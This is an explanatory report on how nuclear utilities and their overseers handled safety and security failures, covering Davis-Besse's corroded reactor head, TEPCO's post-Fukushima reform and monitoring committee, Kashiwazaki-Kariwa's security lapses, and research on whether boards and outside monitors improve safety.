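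Part of the structure has lasted. In January 2021, an executive at Dominion Energy, Millstone's later owner, said employees could still report concerns outside the normal management chain or go directly to the NRC, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). Because it came from management, the statement is better evidence that the program exists than that employees trust it.

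### Davis-Besse: how acid ate through the reactor's lid

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel. The vessel's lid, called the vessel head, weighs 80 tons and is about six inches thick. Tubes pass through the head so that machinery can raise and lower the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a tube cracks, water can seep out and evaporate, leaving acid that can corrode the steel.

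Davis-Besse's staff knew that boric acid could damage the reactor head. In 1987 the plant's independent safety engineering group warned that the acid could severely corrode even very hot steel if water was leaking underneath the deposit. When workers found acid on the head in 1991, they removed all of it and fixed the leaks before restarting the reactor.

By 1996, staff at Davis-Besse had become less careful. They left acid on the reactor head on the grounds that the steel was hot enough to keep it dry, and they did not examine the metal underneath. An earlier safety evaluation that the plant had adopted assumed that visual inspections would reveal any cracked tubes. Investigators from FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, described this change in NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002), a transcript of their presentation to the regulator.

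Other warnings followed. In 1998 and 1999 the plant dealt with acid corrosion on a spray valve, and the NRC took enforcement action as a result. Deposits also clogged the filters of radiation monitors and built up on air coolers inside the containment building. Workers kept cleaning the coolers instead of eliminating the cause. During the 2000 refueling shutdown, rust-colored acid was visible on the head. Workers inspected and cleaned the head through openings of about five by seven inches, but did not clean all of it. FirstEnergy also postponed a modification to the structure above the head that would have given them better access.

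In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. GAO later found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even its low estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

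On March 6, 2002, workers were repairing one of the tubes when it tipped because the steel around it was gone. They cleared away the acid and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, remained. It was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

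### What the reviewers saw

In about 1999, quality assurance staff at Davis-Besse told senior managers that the plant was analyzing the causes of problems poorly, that many problems recurred and that nobody was tracking trends. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," FirstEnergy's nuclear operations chief, Lew Myers, admitted in a transcript, NRC (2002). The quality staff also missed the danger at the reactor head. In 2000 they reported that it had been cleaned thoroughly, but Myers said it was obvious that their reviewer had never gone to look at it.

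The company's nuclear review board met routinely, but usually not at the plant during refueling shutdowns, when workers inspected for boric acid. Myers said the plant was too busy then to host the board. Its members were therefore absent at the only time they could have seen the reactor head, and he suggested that they attend future shutdowns.

The plant's paperwork also made the problem less likely to reach the board. In the late 1990s, Davis-Besse staff gave reports about the acid on the head a low priority and did not consider doing a formal safety evaluation of it, which a review board would normally have read. The board could therefore have read everything on its agenda without learning that staff had left acid on the head.

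Before the 2000 shutdown, managers asked the safety engineering group whether they could delay the modification to the structure above the reactor head by two more refueling cycles. The engineers asked whether the plant was sure it could not do the work sooner, but then agreed to the delay. An NRC official concluded that even this group had "a production focus", and one of FirstEnergy's investigators agreed about this case. The group no longer existed by 2002.

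The NRC's inspectors also knew about the deposits and the clogged filters but did not recognize their importance or fully report them to colleagues. According to GAO, the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less. GAO did not evaluate FirstEnergy's role because other agencies were investigating it.

### Production first, minimum compliance second

FirstEnergy's investigators drew on more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents. They blamed managers for focusing on production and taking only the "minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements", which led the plant to accept equipment in poor condition. Many employees thought serious corrosion could not happen there. Those who followed the research knew that it could, but they expected older plants to leak first because Davis-Besse was one of the younger plants of its type.

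The investigators also concluded, too generously, that the plant's procedures would have prevented the damage if staff had followed them. They themselves found that the instructions on when to consider a safety evaluation no longer included examples and required fewer approval signatures than before. The plant's corrective action board, which reviewed how staff resolved problems, met about once a month and looked mainly at the most serious reports. Its counterpart at FirstEnergy's Beaver Valley plant met weekly and also checked many lower-level reports.

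The team leader and several members came from FirstEnergy's other plants, which gave them some independence from Davis-Besse, but they reported to Myers. An earlier technical investigation was less independent. According to FirstEnergy's *Root Cause Analysis Report*, its assessment of management relied on a member of the company's nuclear review board and a representative of INPO, the industry's peer-review organization. Both the board and INPO had failed to catch the problem.

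The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, Davis-Besse and the wider industry for not learning enough from problems at other plants, and made 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### Surveys before and after the discovery

FirstEnergy had surveyed its employees about safety before anyone found the cavity. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of four statements, as reported in FirstEnergy's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002).

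| Statement | 1999 | January 2002 | August 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can challenge a management decision that is not cautious enough | 48 | 81 | 70 |
| I can raise nuclear safety or quality concerns without fear of retaliation | 73 | 89 | 72 |
| Management is willing to listen to problems | 47 | 72 | 63 |
| Management encourages constructive criticism | 44 | 70 | 52 |

The best results came in January 2002, about two months before the discovery. Employees also filed more problem reports, up from 2,308 in 1999 to 3,478 in 2001. An executive or director who relied on these measures would have thought safety was improving. Surveys were a good way to track the central problem at Millstone, which was fear. Most employees at Davis-Besse said they felt free to speak, but the plant did too little with what they reported.

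The later fall in the scores may partly reflect what employees had learned about their managers. In August 2002 only 39 percent thought management cared more about finding and fixing safety concerns than about cost and schedule.

### Penalties, restart and later trouble

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine ever. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running past the end of 2001. A jury convicted two men of concealing information and making false statements, and acquitted a third, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The two convicted men received probation and small fines.

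FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head, brought in new managers and hired consultants to evaluate the plant's safety culture. In February 2003 the consultants surveyed the staff, conducted 88 interviews and watched people work. They looked for five traits, such as clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from experience. Their report, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, 2003), concluded that these traits were "not yet clearly evident".

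Managers also rated the safety culture of the plant's 21 groups to decide whether the plant was ready to restart. At one point they planned to average the scores, but the company changed the method after NRC inspectors objected that an average could hide a serious weakness among less important results. BP's executives had lost sight of Texas City's overdue inspections in much the same way.

The inspectors thought the reforms had helped overall, but in a November 2003 survey, several important groups gave more negative answers than they had that March. On February 27, 2004, the NRC said it could not yet close that item on its restart checklist (NRC 2004). It approved the restart in March 2004 on the condition that outside organizations conduct annual assessments of the plant for five years. The NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and continued extra inspections through 2009, when it decided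 that FirstEnergy had corrected the underlying problems.

In 2010, workers doing an inspection that the NRC had made mandatory after 2002 found cracks in the tubes again, before they could cause similar damage. This is good evidence that the new inspection rule worked, but weaker evidence about the plant's culture, because the staff were required to look.

Years later the plant's emergency diesel generators failed in tests, and a special NRC inspection found five violations, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Inspectors Find 5 Safety Violations at Davis-Besse Nuke*. In 2021 the parent company, FirstEnergy, agreed to pay $230 million under another deferred prosecution agreement, over a bribery scheme to win state subsidies for Davis-Besse and a second nuclear plant. The scheme did not involve reactor safety, and the earlier reforms had focused on the plant and its operator rather than the parent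 company's dealings with politicians.

### How much credit peer review deserves

The US industry as a whole has improved much more than these two cases suggest. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the 2000s. The NRC's count of significant events per reactor also dropped sharply during the 1990s.

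INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. It evaluated every plant, so there is no group of US reactors without peer review to compare against. Much of the fall in unplanned shutdowns came in the 1980s, when INPO was new and encouraging utilities to reduce them. But the NRC was also imposing new rules, and utilities were replacing equipment and improving training.

The timing fits less well for output, which rose more than twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s. In the late 1990s, many utilities began selling reactors to larger companies that competed to sell electricity. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not worsen after reactors changed owners, and improved on some measures.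 The changes in ownership therefore explain part of the improvement that people might otherwise credit to INPO.

These measures are also better at showing reliability than hidden damage. A reactor can run for months without an unplanned shutdown while acid corrodes its lid, and Davis-Besse's good reputation reduced the number of inspectors who might have noticed. Physical inspections give more direct evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC ordered checks at 68 similar reactors after the discovery, and that an agency spokeswoman said the early results had brought no surprises. Davis-Besse was therefore probably an unusually bad case, but the industry's performance figures had given no sign of the problem there.

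## TEPCO's reform programme and its outside monitoring committee

TEPCO had tried twice to reform its nuclear division before the Fukushima accident in 2011. The first attempt, in 1998, followed the falsification of data on containers for transporting spent fuel. The second followed a much larger scandal in 2002, when the company disclosed that staff had concealed faults at its reactors.

### Why the earlier reforms fell short

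In 2002 TEPCO investigated 29 cases from its inspection records and found that staff had handled 16 of them improperly. It also admitted misconduct during official leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, and the regulator ordered a one-year shutdown of that reactor. By April 15, 2003, TEPCO had shut down all its reactors to repeat the tests. The president and five executives resigned. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) recounts this history and says one underlying reason for the cover-ups was that reporting cracked steel meant a long shutdown for repairs.

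TEPCO responded with a new quality management system, staff exchanges between the nuclear division and other departments, and a monitoring department outside the nuclear division. In 2006 it had to disclose more false data, on seawater temperatures at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and added a way for employees to speak out. The company later concluded that its measures against misconduct had encouraged people to put manuals above everything else.

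TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), an interim report, explained why these efforts had not been enough. Management believed the reactors were already safe, so it did not see the scandals as signs of a deteriorating safety culture. It blamed middle managers and plant staff for them and had no concrete proposals for reform. Authority and responsibility were also unclear, especially at the top.

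The same weaknesses affected how TEPCO dealt with tsunamis. In 2002 it estimated that the highest likely wave at Fukushima Daiichi would be 5.4 to 5.7 meters. In 2008 its own staff calculated that flooding could reach 15.7 meters if a large earthquake struck a nearby part of the ocean trench. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study this scenario and did not build defenses in the meantime. It later admitted that it had regarded the regulator's possible demands as a risk in themselves. TEPCO had also had a physical warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded part of Fukushima Daiichi and disabled an emergency generator.

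TEPCO gave this frank account only under pressure, after critics had dismissed its first accident report, in June 2012, as self-justification. The new diagnosis was broad enough to fit almost any failure, so it gave little help in deciding which of the many proposed reforms mattered most.

### A committee with a foreign chair

On September 11, 2012, TEPCO set up three bodies, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform*. An internal task force led by the president would write and carry out the reforms. A team that included outside legal and technical experts would investigate. The Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee would advise the board of directors and check progress, meeting every two months at first.

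Dale Klein, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, chaired the committee. Its other outside members were Barbara Judge, who had chaired the UK Atomic Energy Authority; Kenichi Ohmae, a management consultant trained as a nuclear engineer; and Masafumi Sakurai, a former prosecutor who had served on the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident. They had much less reason than TEPCO's managers to defend the company's past decisions.

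Klein's committee had a weak formal position, however. It advised TEPCO's own board and could not order a repair or stop work. TEPCO's *New Framework for the Nuclear Reform* lists the company's chairman, Kazuhiko Shimokobe, among the committee's members. Little Harbor, the outside organization at Millstone, had reported to the utility and the regulator at the same time.

The committee did get publicity, because TEPCO published documents from its meetings and Klein spoke at press conferences. Members also discussed the reform plan with the task force between meetings, so they could influence a proposal before the company committed to it.

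### The internal oversight office

The committee met only occasionally, so TEPCO also wanted a permanent internal body to question the nuclear division. TEPCO's December 2012 draft proposed an office that would be independent of the division, have a head recruited from outside the company, and report to the president. By March 2013 TEPCO had moved the office under the board of directors. Named the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, it was to assess how executives ran the nuclear business and report its findings to the directors. Its first head was John Crofts, a British nuclear safety specialist.

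This change addressed a problem that TEPCO had identified in its own history. An office that reported only to the president could not take an objection to anyone else if the president wanted the reactors running. But the office's direct link to the directors may have weakened later. By 2021 it was presenting its results each quarter to a meeting of executive officers, though it may have continued to report to the board as well, according to *検証報告書* (2021), a report by the outside reviewers of the Independent Review Committee on Nuclear Material Physical Protection.

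### The 2013 reform plan

TEPCO blamed the accident on weak safety awareness, technical ability and communication. Managers had treated keeping the reactors running as their most important challenge because they assumed safety was already assured. Its reform plan had six measures.

| Measure | What TEPCO planned to do |
|---|---|
| Management | Train executives in nuclear safety and regularly assess their awareness of it |
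| Oversight | Create the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office |
| Backup protection | Ask staff for quick, affordable improvements and learn from accidents elsewhere |
| Communication | Appoint specialists to discuss risks openly with the public and regulators |
| Emergency command | Limit how many people each supervisor directs and make the chain of command clear |
| Technical skills | Have employees do more emergency repairs themselves instead of relying on contractors |

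TEPCO also strengthened its plants. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where it expected a tsunami of up to 8.3 meters, it built defenses to a height of 15 meters. It added backup generators, power supply trucks and new ways to cool the reactors.

Under the plan, it was easy to check whether an office or a wall existed but harder to measure awareness. The December draft proposed asking nuclear leaders' bosses, colleagues, subordinates and contractors, as well as people living near the plants, for their opinions of those leaders. Such assessments might identify an arrogant manager, but they depend on people feeling safe enough to answer honestly, which was one of the conditions TEPCO was trying to create.

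### How TEPCO measured progress

TEPCO published quarterly progress reports from 2013 until at least February 2018, according to its *Efforts towards Nuclear Safety Reform*. By 2021 it described five layers of checking: self-assessment, reviews by nuclear managers, internal oversight, the board with its monitoring committee, and outside organizations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

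Many of the metrics were counts of activity. TEPCO's *原子力安全改革の取り組み状況* (2021), a presentation to the committee, compared the number of problem reports employees filed in a quarter with the year before. Reports rose from 10 to 500 at Fukushima Daiichi and from 300 to 600 at its neighbor, Fukushima Daini, but stayed at 800 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Managers at every site were going out to observe work three or four times a month. The nuclear division had completed 187 of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office's 199 recommendations, or 94 percent.

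A high completion rate shows that managers were not ignoring the office, but a division can complete 94 percent of its recommendations while a more serious hazard that the office never asked about gets worse.

TEPCO's handling of a new tsunami estimate is better evidence of change. On April 21, 2020, a Japanese government panel published a model indicating that waves might top the sea wall TEPCO was building at Fukushima Daiichi. The head of decommissioning heard the next day, and the president heard on April 27. On April 28 the company decided to provide more equipment and training, and in the 2021 fiscal year it began building another wall. TEPCO described this sequence to its committee in *原子力安全改革の取り組み状況* (2022). In 2008 the company had referred a similar warning for further study. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since after 2011 no executive could have dismissed a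 tsunami forecast for that site, but the information did reach the president and lead to a decision within a week.

### From rebuke to praise

The committee criticized TEPCO in public, and more openly than BP's monitor after Texas City ever criticized BP. In July 2013 TEPCO admitted, after weeks of doubt, that contaminated groundwater was leaking from Fukushima Daiichi into the sea. At the committee's meeting on July 26, with the press present, Klein told TEPCO's president that the company's handling of the leak suggested it did not know what it was doing and was not keeping the public informed.

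The problem continued after the rebuke. In 2015 TEPCO had to investigate why it had failed to disclose information about a drainage channel at the same plant. It also investigated badly laid cables at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and reported on them in January 2016. It then investigated its own statements about the earthquake resistance of that plant's emergency building.

The committee's later reports were mixed. According to Japan's nuclear industry association, JAIF, the committee called the removal of spent fuel from Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 4 a "big step forward" and praised TEPCO for sharing the lessons of the accident abroad. It also wanted more effort on contaminated water. By January 2019 the committee was concentrating on five subjects: governance, staff training, communication, safety culture and internal oversight.

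On February 4, 2020, the committee concluded that TEPCO was assessing itself more strictly and had made significant progress in strengthening its organization and governance. It also asked the company's internal auditors to keep checking the work. Its praise was for governance, and the committee did not find that every plant was safe. Yet when it gave this praise, equipment for detecting intruders at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been breaking down and staying broken for long periods since 2018.

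### The borrowed identity card

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan, is Japan's largest nuclear plant. TEPCO needed to restart it to earn money while paying for the Fukushima cleanup. Two nuclear security failures there tested the reforms. Nuclear security means protecting a plant and its radioactive material from theft, sabotage and intruders.

On September 20, 2020, a reactor operator used a colleague's identity card to enter a central control room. At the electronic identity check, he got the guards to register him again under the other man's name. A guard sensed that something was wrong but let him through.

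TEPCO told the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which regulates Japanese reactors, the next day. The public learned of it four months later, from a news report on January 22, 2021, which TEPCO confirmed the following day. Some secrecy about a gap in a plant's defenses is reasonable, but four months is a long time for a company that had promised to publish bad news faster.

The operator was an employee and did no damage. The regulator and TEPCO found that people at the plant did not think of colleagues as a possible threat. But insiders can be more dangerous than strangers because they know where the important equipment is and already have permission to approach some of it. The outside reviewers thought years without an incident had made employees careless. TEPCO had made a similar mistake before 2011, when it took the absence of a severe accident as a reason not to prepare for one.

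### The broken detectors

On January 27, 2021, TEPCO told the regulator that a contractor had accidentally damaged an intruder detector. The regulator asked about the other detectors. TEPCO reported 12 more failures on February 12 and another three by February 18, and said it had backup measures in place for all of them. The regulator found the backup measures inadequate at ten of the 15 locations, and at six of those the problem had lasted more than 30 days.

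One backup method was to watch the area by camera, but a single guard at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might have to watch several cameras at once and could miss someone on one screen while looking at another. Some of TEPCO's guards knew that the backup measures did not work, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *東京電力柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失事案の概要*. TEPCO had repaired everything by March 5, and nobody found evidence of an intrusion.

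The Japan Times (2021) reported that the regulator gave the failures its worst rating, which it had never used before. On April 14, 2021, the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. This was in effect a ban on operation, because the company could not restart a reactor without loading fuel.

The detectors broke down partly because the plant had kept renewing the leases on old equipment instead of replacing it. It had also changed its maintenance arrangements without studying the consequences. The security group had too few capable staff, and its low status made this worse. Employees described it as a place for people who had caused trouble elsewhere, and some workers shouted at guards when the queue at the gates took 30 minutes or more. TEPCO's president regularly sent employees messages about safety, but none explicitly mentioned security until the two failures came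 to light.

### Three internal checks that missed the problem

TEPCO's plan for managing risk relied on successive internal checks. Plant managers were supposed to control the danger, headquarters to supervise them, and internal auditors to examine both. The outside reviewers, led by a former senior prosecutor, interviewed 29 people and traced how each check had failed.

The plant's chief received an annual report on security equipment that described general trends and left out individual detectors. He said he had not known how long repairs were taking. The official responsible for security at the plant rarely visited the security group. One department head could not see the defect reports because he lacked the security experience required for access.

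Headquarters met about once a week with security staff from TEPCO's three nuclear plants. At one meeting, people from headquarters and the two Fukushima plants questioned having one guard watch several cameras. Staff from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa replied that the regulator had never objected. The manager from headquarters had doubts but did not press the point, and TEPCO's rules did not make clear whether headquarters could give orders to the plant's security group. At these meetings, staff asked whether each failed detector had a backup in place, but not whether anyone had repaired the detector.

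The internal auditors came closest to catching the problem. Their regular audits left out security because the plant's security rules, unlike its safety rules, did not require audits. They covered security in special audits in 2018 and 2019, and in 2019 they wrote that some equipment was taking a long time to repair. They did not record this as a failing because they had no clear standard for acceptable repair times. They were also barred from seeing the most secret documents, and none of them had worked in security.

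Someone in each of these groups had part of the information. Workers had raised doubts about the backup measures with the security group's managers, other plants had questioned the cameras, and auditors had recorded the delays. TEPCO's own investigators similarly concluded that the company had failed to correct the problem despite warnings from inside and outside.

### Had the monitors looked at security?

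There is little sign that the monitoring committee or the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office paid much attention to security before 2021. Security was not among the committee's five subjects in 2019. The outside reviewers listed the oversight office among the bodies responsible for safety culture but not among those responsible for security. In the recent recommendations that TEPCO presented to the committee, the office asked for better training of control room operators, more careful reorganization, clearer design requirements and stricter follow-up of self-assessments.

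Secrecy probably contributed. If a department head at the plant could not read reports about broken detectors, foreign committee members were unlikely to see them. But a company can limit who knows camera positions and still tell its overseers how many detectors are broken and how long they have been broken.

The slides TEPCO presented to the committee on January 27, 2021, covered tsunami walls, emergency drills and public communication. They did not mention the identity card case, which the company had confirmed four days earlier, or the damaged detector, which it reported that same day.

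The monitors' focus on safety does not fully excuse them, because a third failure surfaced that same day. On January 27 TEPCO discovered that it had not finished installing new safety equipment at Unit 7, though it had announced on January 12 that the work was complete. Later checks found 89 places where workers had left out fire detectors, fire dampers, or seals against fire and flooding. TEPCO also found 105 fire detectors in the wrong positions and 23 pieces of equipment with problems such as missing weld tests. This was ordinary nuclear safety work at the company's most important plant, and TEPCO thought the causes overlapped with those of the security failures.

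In a warning added to its conclusions on March 31, 2021, the committee told TEPCO to remember that people make mistakes, which is why a plant needs several layers of protection, and to make sure everyone understood their responsibilities. The advice was sensible, but TEPCO should not have needed it after spending eight years on a reform plan.

### What employees thought of the reforms

In a 2021 survey, the outside reviewers asked TEPCO's nuclear staff whether each weakness that had contributed to earlier scandals still existed when the two security failures occurred. The table shows the answers from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in percent. The remaining employees gave neutral answers.

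| Weakness | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Information stayed within closed groups | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| TEPCO announced remedies but did not carry them out | 46.1 | 28.4 |
| Responsibility for work was unclear | 49.5 | 19.0 |
| Getting work done came before safety | 55.4 | 23.7 |

In answer to another question, 54.4 percent said they had not found it hard to speak honestly at work. The reviewers concluded that TEPCO had improved somewhat but had not solved these problems. Their evidence for improvement is weaker than their evidence that problems remained, because they had no earlier answers to the same questions for comparison. Respondents may also have judged the company more harshly after months of bad publicity.

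Employees' written comments help to explain the numbers. Some said that every scandal brought more rules, which people stopped following in any meaningful way as their workload grew. Others had stopped raising problems because nothing changed. TEPCO described the same cycle to its monitoring committee in March 2022. After each incident, managers had added measures that the organization could not sustain, staff had complied only superficially, and the lost time and attention had led to the next incident. The company planned to remove, reduce or change some of these measures. Boeing made a similar mistake when it kept lengthening its instructions for removing parts.

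### How the regulator lifted the ban

The regulator planned about 2,000 person-hours of additional inspection when it announced its response, according to Japan's economy and energy ministry (METI, 2021). Its inspectors worked in three phases, and its commissioners visited the plant and questioned TEPCO's president. On December 27, 2023, the regulator lifted the ban and reconfirmed that TEPCO was fit to operate nuclear reactors (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の核物質防護に係る追加検査及び東京電力に対する原子炉設置者としての適格性判断の再確認*, 2024).

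The ban gave TEPCO a stronger reason to act than the committee's advice had. The company lost money every month the plant stayed idle, and it could not end the ban by reporting that it had completed a list of recommendations. The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production put similar pressure on Boeing.

TEPCO also set up a second outside committee, made up of security experts, which it announced in *Establishment of an Expert Nuclear Security Assessment Committee* (2021). The committee first met in December 2021, three months after the outside reviewers had recommended a similar body. It filled the gap in the existing committee's work, but each committee could now assume that a problem lying between safety and security was the other's responsibility.

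TEPCO also tried to get bad news to its top executives faster. In the 2021 fiscal year, its risk managers sent 117 immediate email alerts to the president and other executives about problems such as plant faults and possible violations, according to *原子力安全改革の取り組み状況*, TEPCO's September 2022 report to the monitoring committee. Such alerts would help with a sudden event, but a detector that has been out of order for months might never trigger one, because nothing new happens on any particular day.

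### Security lapses after the ban

IAEA inspectors spent several days at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in March 2024. They confirmed that TEPCO was continuing to improve its security and recommended further work, Nordot reported.

More lapses followed. In February 2025 the regulator told other nuclear companies about a case at the plant in which guards had not checked properly and someone had brought in items that could be used for sabotage. It used the case to show why safety and security departments need to share information. That November it disclosed that an employee had mishandled confidential security documents. TEPCO's shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day, according to China Daily's *Japan's watchdog flags document mishandling at TEPCO nuclear plant* (2025).

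These cases were less serious than months of broken detectors, and closer inspection probably revealed some of them. But guards had again let something through without a proper check, more than three years after TEPCO began retraining its staff because of the identity card.

In January 2026, TEPCO restarted Unit 6, its first reactor to run since the Fukushima accident. It stopped the reactor soon afterward because of an alarm in the control rod equipment and started it again in February. A construction problem has delayed Unit 7, whose safety work TEPCO wrongly declared finished in 2021.

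It is unclear whether the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee still exists. It was active in September 2022, ten years after TEPCO created it, but the company set no public end date and no conditions for closing it. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the regulator required five years of outside assessments and then announced that it was satisfied. If TEPCO's committee has stopped meeting, it did so without a comparable public judgment on whether the company still needed it.

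### Falsified earthquake data at Chubu Electric

Another Japanese utility, Chubu Electric, has since had a scandal more like TEPCO's 2002 scandal. In January 2026 it disclosed that staff had manipulated earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka nuclear plant. The company had told the regulator that it ran 20 simulations of an earthquake and used the one closest to the average, but staff had sometimes chosen the result they wanted and then selected the other simulations to make it look average.

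Chubu Electric's internal review did not expose the full extent of the misconduct. Outside lawyers uncovered more of it, and the affair ended in resignations in September 2026. An internal reviewer who received only the final 20 simulations would have found the calculation correct. To detect the manipulation, someone had to ask what other simulations the staff had run and why they had left them out.

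## What research says about whether such reforms work and last

A single company's history cannot show what would have happened without its reforms, so statistical studies compare many companies. Few of these studies examine the kinds of safety bodies that BP, Boeing and TEPCO created, and most measure ordinary injuries or legal violations because disasters are too rare to compare.

### Boards and accident rates

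There is little research on board safety committees. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviews 49 sources published up to May 2017. Sixteen consisted entirely of recommendations, and none tested how a board's activities affect safety.

Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, analyzed 1,309 yearly observations of large Australian listed companies from 2009 to 2021. Companies whose boards had a social responsibility committee scored 9.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of commitment to health and safety. But the scale is based on whether a company has a safety policy, a safety team, safety training and a certified management system, and a company can have all four and still neglect a major hazard.

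Companies in dangerous industries also scored 5.7 points higher on this scale, presumably because danger leads companies to build safety programs. The same problem affects any simple comparison of companies with and without safety committees. Many companies, including Boeing, form a committee because they have had an accident. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020), in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, write that companies resist central control of risks and restructure only after a major accident. Companies with committees may therefore have worse records than those without, which would make the committees look useless. Comparing one company before and after it forms a committee has the opposite bias, because a company that forms one after its worst year will probably do better the next year even if the committee does nothing.

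Researchers can avoid much of this problem when a rule forces companies to change. In 2003 the two main US stock exchanges began requiring a majority of independent directors on each board. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. They studied 377 parent companies, 88 of them affected, and nearly 1,600 workplaces, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. At the affected companies' workplaces, injury and illness rates fell 9 percent relative to the average, and the probability of a safety violation fell 17 percent (for example, from 10 percent to 8.3 percent), they report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). The affected companies also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's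 pay to safety.

However, another analysis of the same era's board reforms found that injuries rose at companies whose boards became independent, and that those companies became less likely to tie pay to safety. It is therefore unclear whether independent directors reduce even ordinary injuries. Neither analysis tested safety committees or measured explosions and crashes.

There seems to be no comparable study of whether directors with technical expertise prevent accidents. The nearest evidence is about accounting. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) found less earnings manipulation at companies with industry experts on their audit committees. Research on product recalls has looked at directors' sex instead of their expertise. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* covers 4,271 medical product recalls from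 2002 to 2013. According to Friedman, in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, companies with women on their boards announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. Quicker recalls limit the harm from defects, but they do not show that a company makes fewer defective products.

Studies of shop-floor safety committees made up of workers and managers have had mixed results. Pennsylvania gives companies with a certified committee a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance. Injuries fell no faster at those companies than at others, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. But *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, by Smith, Kirk and colleagues, linked state laws on safety committees to less severe injuries in manufacturing between 1992 and 1997.

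### What happens when a monitor leaves

The evidence on outside monitors is better. US courts sometimes impose monitors through plea deals, as in BP's 2013 case, but prosecutors more often require them in agreements that suspend or avoid a prosecution. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 such agreements with listed companies between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. While a monitor was in place, companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than those with similar agreements but no monitor. The average company had 46 violations over the whole period, so the difference is roughly 8 to 12. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

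Prosecutors tend to impose monitors in more serious cases, so companies with monitors already differed from those without. The researchers got similar results when they matched companies on the terms of their agreements and other characteristics. The use of monitors has also depended partly on which administration was in office, which makes the comparison more credible. The researchers found no drop in environmental inspections, as there might have been if regulators looked less closely at companies that already had a monitor. The improvement began and ended with the monitor, so the monitor probably had something to do with it, whereas a lasting improvement could have come from new managers or the shock of prosecution.

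The study provides less evidence about industrial safety. Foreign bribery accounted for 27 of the 59 monitorships, and the violations ranged from accounting fraud to pollution. A monitor who checks a company's ethics program may not make its equipment, such as relief valves, any safer.

Monitors who stayed longer or had done similar work before left more lasting changes in a company's ethics and compliance norms. The researchers measured those norms by analyzing how executives spoke in the unscripted parts of investor calls, which is weak evidence of what happens in a factory. They also estimated that monitors cost companies about 2 percent of net income, and found that monitored companies became less innovative, judging by their patents. These effects may explain why managers lose interest once they are free to.

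### Why an accident-free decade proves little

Suppose a company has had one disaster every five years on average. If disasters strike independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number per year. Without any improvement, the company would average two disasters in ten years, and its chance of having none in that time would be e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If reforms halved the risk, the average would fall to one disaster in ten years, and the chance of none would rise to e^(−1), or about 37 percent.

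Ten clear years are therefore only about 2.7 times as likely if the reforms worked as if they did nothing. Someone who initially thought the reforms were equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing should now see about a 73 percent chance that they worked. It would take about 30 clear years for the evidence to favor the reforms by 20 to 1, and most of the people who carried them out would have retired by then.

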